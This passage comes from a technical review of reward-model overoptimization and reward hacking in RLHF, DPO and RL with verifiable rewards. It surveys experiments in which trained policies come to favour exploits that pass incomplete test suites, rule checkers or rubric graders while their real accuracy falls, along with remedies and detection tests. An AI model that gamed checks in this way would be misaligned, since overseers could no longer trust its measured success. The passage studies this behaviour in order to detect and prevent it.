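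The language-model test is much weaker evidence. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1B Llama model with one random seed on 500 prompts, choosing the best of eight responses to each. The "true" preference was based on the likelihood a frozen model of the same size assigned to each response. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the corrected policy won 63% of the non-tied comparisons scored by a judge model. However, its training used the "true" preferences to choose among the eight responses, and standard training did not.

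A second version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. It won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. The paper's one-sided test gives p = 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The experiment suggests a small benefit at most and doesn't show that standard iterated RLHF collapses in language models.

### Methods that train on fixed responses

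Direct preference optimization (DPO), in its usual form, trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β log(p_θ(y)/p_ref(y)) as the reward of a response and raises this quantity for the preferred response relative to the other. The shift still occurs because the comparisons cover only the responses in the dataset, and the policy can come to favor others that no annotator has judged. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of methods like DPO, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs, DPO got worse when training continued beyond 100,000 samples. To imitate on-policy data, weighted preference optimization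 (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for both responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the correct weight divides these probabilities by the initial policy's, so WPO's weight is right only if the initial policy was equally likely to write every response. WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings in the table. When there were few comparisons to learn from, both did better than the methods that generate new responses.

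### Detecting the drift

A reward model's errors can't be detected from its scores alone, so most diagnostics need a more reliable judge, such as human annotators or a stronger model. The judge has to evaluate responses from the current policy, because the reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons can stay high as the policy drifts. A simple check is to sample pairs of responses from the policy at intervals and measure how often the reward model and the judge prefer the same one. Ackermann and colleagues used this measure in their two-dimensional experiment.

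Average scores can hide disagreement about the responses that matter most to training. Suppose the reward model overrates half of the responses by 1 point and underrates the rest by 1 point. Its mean score is correct, but the policy will move toward the overrated half. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy statistic. The discrepancy rose again at high KL in every round, even those with similar mean scores.

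The KL divergence from the initial policy is easier to track because it needs no judge, but a value that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in reward.

When a reward model is updated on new labels, the changes in its scores can also reveal earlier errors. A response whose score fell was probably overrated before the update. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model run, an error estimate based on these changes had the same sign as the true error for 93% of the responses they checked. The method works only when the new labels cover responses similar to those being checked.

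### What each remedy changes

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Reweighting changes which old comparisons the reward model fits most closely. Of these remedies, only fresh labels add information about how good the policy's current responses are.

Domain adaptation methods try to adapt the reward model to the current policy's responses without those labels. One version of Reward Learning on Policy, a method from 2024, samples ten responses to each prompt and groups them by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method treats a response from it as better than a response from another group. But common responses aren't necessarily good. In the example at β = 0.25, 97% of responses are overrated, so the largest group would probably consist of overrated responses. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the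 method, and it did worse than PPO in three of four settings.

Ensembles combine several reward models by averaging their scores or, in the pessimistic version, taking the lowest. Suppose three models each overrate a different 1% of responses by 2 points. Their average then overrates 3% of responses by 0.67 points. At β = 0.25, these responses grow to 31% of the policy's output, and the ensemble overrates that output by 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.94 for a single model. Taking the lowest score removes the error entirely. But neither method helps if all three models overrate the same 1%, and models trained on the same comparisons may well share their errors. Taking the lowest score can also keep the policy from moving toward good responses on which the models disagree.

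Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their scores worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging and pessimism both did substantially better, and nearly matched a single model trained on all the data. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses.

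| Remedy | What it changes | Error that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | how far the policy moves | all errors within that distance | no better gold score at a given KL in Gao and colleagues' runs |
| Fresh labels | the reward model's data | errors that the next policy finds | large gains that flattened after about three rounds |
| Reweighting | the influence of each old comparison | errors where old comparisons are scarce | 3 to 28 points above PPO, with much of the gain in one test due to a new KL reference |
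| Domain adaptation | the reward model's data, without labels | wrong guesses about which response is better | below PPO in three of four settings |
| Averaged ensemble | errors that the models don't share | shared errors | no clear gain with small reward models, more with larger ones |
| Pessimism | the score of responses on which models disagree | shared errors, and good responses it underrates | close to the best method with larger reward models |
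| Steering correction | the reward for responses that retraining would mark down | errors in estimating the correction | clear gain in simulation, small gain in one language-model run |

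## Does the shift also cause reward hacking when a program checks the answers?

A program that checks answers applies the same rule throughout training, so it does not go out of date as a reward model does. But the rule can be incomplete, and the checker may then accept wrong responses, called exploits here. For example, a test suite may accept a program that fails on inputs the tests omit. The checker's error rate is an average over the policy's responses, so it rises when the policy produces exploits more often.

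### How a 3% error rate becomes 93%

Suppose the initial policy answers a problem correctly 2% of the time and produces an exploit 3% of the time, and the checker accepts both but rejects everything else. The checker then misjudges only 3% of the initial policy's responses. At the KL-penalized optimum described earlier, responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so exploits remain 1.5 times as common as correct answers. Once nearly all of the policy's responses pass the checker, about 60% of them are exploits.

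Ordinary gradient steps can do worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work through a policy with one logit each for a correct response, an exploit and a rejected response. If p is the total probability of acceptance, the log-odds of the exploit against the correct response change at the rate

(1 − p)(p_exploit − p_correct)

so whichever is more common pulls further ahead. Following their equations from the same starting point gives these figures:

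| Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 71.8% | 15.3% | 56.5% |
| 99.0% | 5.5% | 93.4% |

The reward rises throughout, but accuracy rises and then falls. If the policy had started with 3% correct answers and 2% exploits, the last two columns would be swapped.

### When exploits gain on correct answers

In a language model, responses share weights, so an update toward one response also affects others. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the average gradients of the log-probability for correct responses, exploits and rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

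(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q ‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. It can also be negative, and then it holds exploits back. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so exploits can make further exploits more likely.

In a simulation with a simple policy, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, where q is the share of accepted responses that were exploits. When q was 10%, the sum started at −0.6 and accuracy rose throughout training. At 30%, the sum started at 0.2 and accuracy rose, then fell. At 50%, the sum started at 1 and accuracy fell throughout. Changing only the rejected responses, so that the first term started at −3, made accuracy rise throughout in the 30% case too, so the checker's initial error rate alone doesn't determine whether training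 will lead to hacking.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check but gave a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test responses that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, but accuracy had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds gave the same pattern.

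Hacking was easy to produce in this setup because the team had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and exploits were already more common than correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how training amplifies an existing exploit, but not how a model finds one.

Training logs alone cannot guarantee that such a failure is detected. If the correct responses and the exploits among the accepted responses traded labels, the checker would still give the same rewards, the trainer would make the same updates, and every logged quantity, including the mismatch, would be identical. Guaranteed detection therefore requires outside information about correctness. In the same experiment, adding a correction based on correctness labels for a random quarter of accepted responses raised accuracy to 95.2%, using an average of 72 labels per run.

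### Exploits that work on one prompt or on many

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) asked why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking while others find that the model merely keeps the errors it started with. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could compute the probability of every response exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each problem. They kept the error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

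Sharing matters because problems that reject a wrong answer also push its probability down. If the average pass rate is V, a wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it doesn't. Suppose the checker accepts it on a share u of problems, the model is equally likely to give it on each, and an update on one problem carries over equally to the others. The net push is then proportional to

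u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

An exploit that works on half of the problems becomes more common while the pass rate is 40% and less common once the pass rate reaches 80%. In general, the share of problems on which the exploit works has to be weighted by how likely the model is to give the wrong answer on each problem and by how strongly the gradients align. Other effects of similar size also influence the exploit, so the formula indicates the direction of change but doesn't predict the exploit's final rate.

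Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the reward-earning responses were wrong, averaged over problems. The table shows by how many percentage points this share changed, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training | Exploit works on 1 problem | Exploit works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate chosen by training reward | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 3 × 10⁻³ | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled groups of 8 | −10.3 | +66.3 |

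The +2.8 change is within the noise. The final rates in those ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, below the starting value. The larger learning rate made the change large. At learning rates of 10⁻² and above, even the exploit that worked on one problem grew in all ten runs, so whether an exploit is suppressed also depends on the learning rate.

To check that shared weights cause the difference, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems sharing the exploit then had almost no effect. When the exploit worked on only one problem, a strong KL penalty kept the hacking rate at its starting value instead of letting it fall, and accuracy was 82.1% rather than 97.8%.

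They also compared two repairs to a checker, each removing the same number of wrong answers it accepted. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems left accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. Training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the difference could not be seen from it. We don't know whether this carries over to full-size language models, because their exploits are rarely one identical string and the team planted the ones tested here in advance.

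### Random errors, incomplete rules and rubric graders

A checker's errors do less harm if the policy cannot learn to trigger them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the errors as random and corrects the update for their rates. If a checker randomly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer still earns more on average (0.9) than a wrong one (0.2), but an exploit that always passes earns 1, which is more than either.

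Incomplete rules cause the second kind of error. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check constraints such as the number of numerals in a response, but not whether the response answers the question. Across five model configurations, training on these checks raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100. Response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

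Rubric graders fall between a program and a reward model. A rubric lists written criteria for a good response, and a language model decides whether a response meets each one. The criteria and the grader stay fixed, but the grader interprets text and can make systematic mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training grader had newly credited, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected.

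| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score kept improving. But the stronger grader didn't fix omissions in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model.

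Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those responses fell when the rubric was removed. In each run, this drop had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. This is compatible with the limit that Moya and colleagues proved, which rules out a guarantee for every possible definition of correctness but allows a signal that works on particular tasks.

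### Does sampling mismatch raise or lower hacking?

Reward hacking can occur without a mismatch between rollouts and updates. In most of their runs, Li, Pandey and Chen computed the exact expected update from all 100 answers, so there were no rollouts to become stale and no separate engine whose probabilities could differ from the trainer's. Moya and colleagues sampled a fresh batch for each update, which rules out policy lag.

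A search of preprints found no experiment that tests whether a mismatch makes hacking more or less likely by varying staleness or engine discrepancy and measuring hacking. The closest studies vary staleness and report accuracy. In the runs of Xu and colleagues, training reward and validation accuracy fell together at collapse, which is not the pattern of hacking. But this comparison could miss hacking if the same answer-matching rule produces both the reward and the accuracy, because an exploit would then count as a success in both. The mismatch could affect hacking in at least three ways, all untested.

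**Old rollouts that contain exploits.** A stale engine keeps sampling from an earlier policy. If an exploit was rare under that policy, the trainer gets fewer chances to reinforce it, so lag would slow its growth. Reusing successful responses could speed it up, because the checker counts exploits as successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tried such reuse with genuine solutions, and the model made its breakthrough earlier than with plain GRPO but then converged more slowly. Exploits might also take off earlier and then spread more slowly.

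**Biased updates on negative examples.** Negative advantages suppress exploits that work on few prompts, but both the mismatch and its corrections can weaken or strengthen those updates. If an exploit works on 40% of prompts and the pass rate is 50%, the push up is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the push down is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the exploit declines. If a mask discarded half of the negative updates, the push down would be 0.15 and the exploit would grow. A stale engine without a mask could instead strengthen the push down, because it keeps sampling rejected responses that the trainer has already made unlikely.

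**Weaker limits on policy movement.** *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that updates with a fixed clip become more brittle as staleness grows, and it adjusts the clip to the observed staleness. If a clip doesn't limit how far the policy moves, the policy might reach exploits sooner, as it did with larger learning rates in the multiplication experiment. But the run might also collapse before the policy learns to use them.

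### A test that separates the failures

At regular intervals, a developer can sample responses from the current weights to a fixed set of held-out prompts and score each response with both the training checker and an independent check. Because both score the same responses, any gap between the results comes from the checkers rather than the prompts. The mismatch measurements described earlier are the third piece of evidence.

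The independent check could be a larger hidden test suite, a formal proof or an expert's judgment, but it must be able to catch errors that the training checker misses. A stronger grader may not be independent enough, since the two graders in the rubric study made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. If an expert labels 200 accepted responses and finds 20 of them wrong, the estimated exploit share is 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. If the expert finds none, the share could still be as high as about 1.5%.

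| Training reward | Independent success | Mismatch | What it suggests | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | steady | reward hacking | that the mismatch had no influence |
| falls | falls | grows | collapse from lag or numerical discrepancy | that the mismatch came first |
| falls | falls | steady | an optimization fault or a bug | that the engine and trainer agree on prefixes missing from the rollouts |
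| rises | falls | grows | hacking, with a possible second failure | whether either made the other worse |
| rises | rises | grows | useful learning in a run that may become unstable | that a collapse will follow |
| high and flat | flat | steady | a reward that no longer distinguishes responses | that the accepted responses are correct |

The last row is easy to mistake for hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could tell the two apart because they trained with flawed checkers and also measured the true score of every rollout with an exact checker. Their model had to name the factors behind an access-control decision. When the flawed checker ignored unnecessary factors, the model padded its lists, and its final score from that checker was 0.94 even though its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the flawed checker looked only at the decision,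 the model got full marks almost at once, so 137 of 150 steps had no learning signal and the true score barely changed.

These patterns are correlations, and updates that fail to carry over from the trainer to the engine can complicate them further. Restarting from one checkpoint in four ways gives stronger evidence:

| | Original checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Original sampling** | reproduces the failure | tests whether exploits caused it |
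| **Fresh rollouts from a matched engine** | tests whether the mismatch caused it | tests whether a third cause remains |

If repairing the checker restores independent success while the sampling stays the same, the failure was probably hacking. If matching the engine restores it while the checker stays the same, the mismatch was probably involved. All four runs need the same learning rate, because lowering it can suppress the mismatch, as *Beyond Precision* found, and can also change how much the policy hacks.

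The two runs with the original checker also test whether mismatch affects hacking, which is still an open question. Their exploit shares should be compared at the same training reward as well as at the same step, because stale rollouts can slow all learning, and a model that has learned less may produce fewer exploits for that reason alone.
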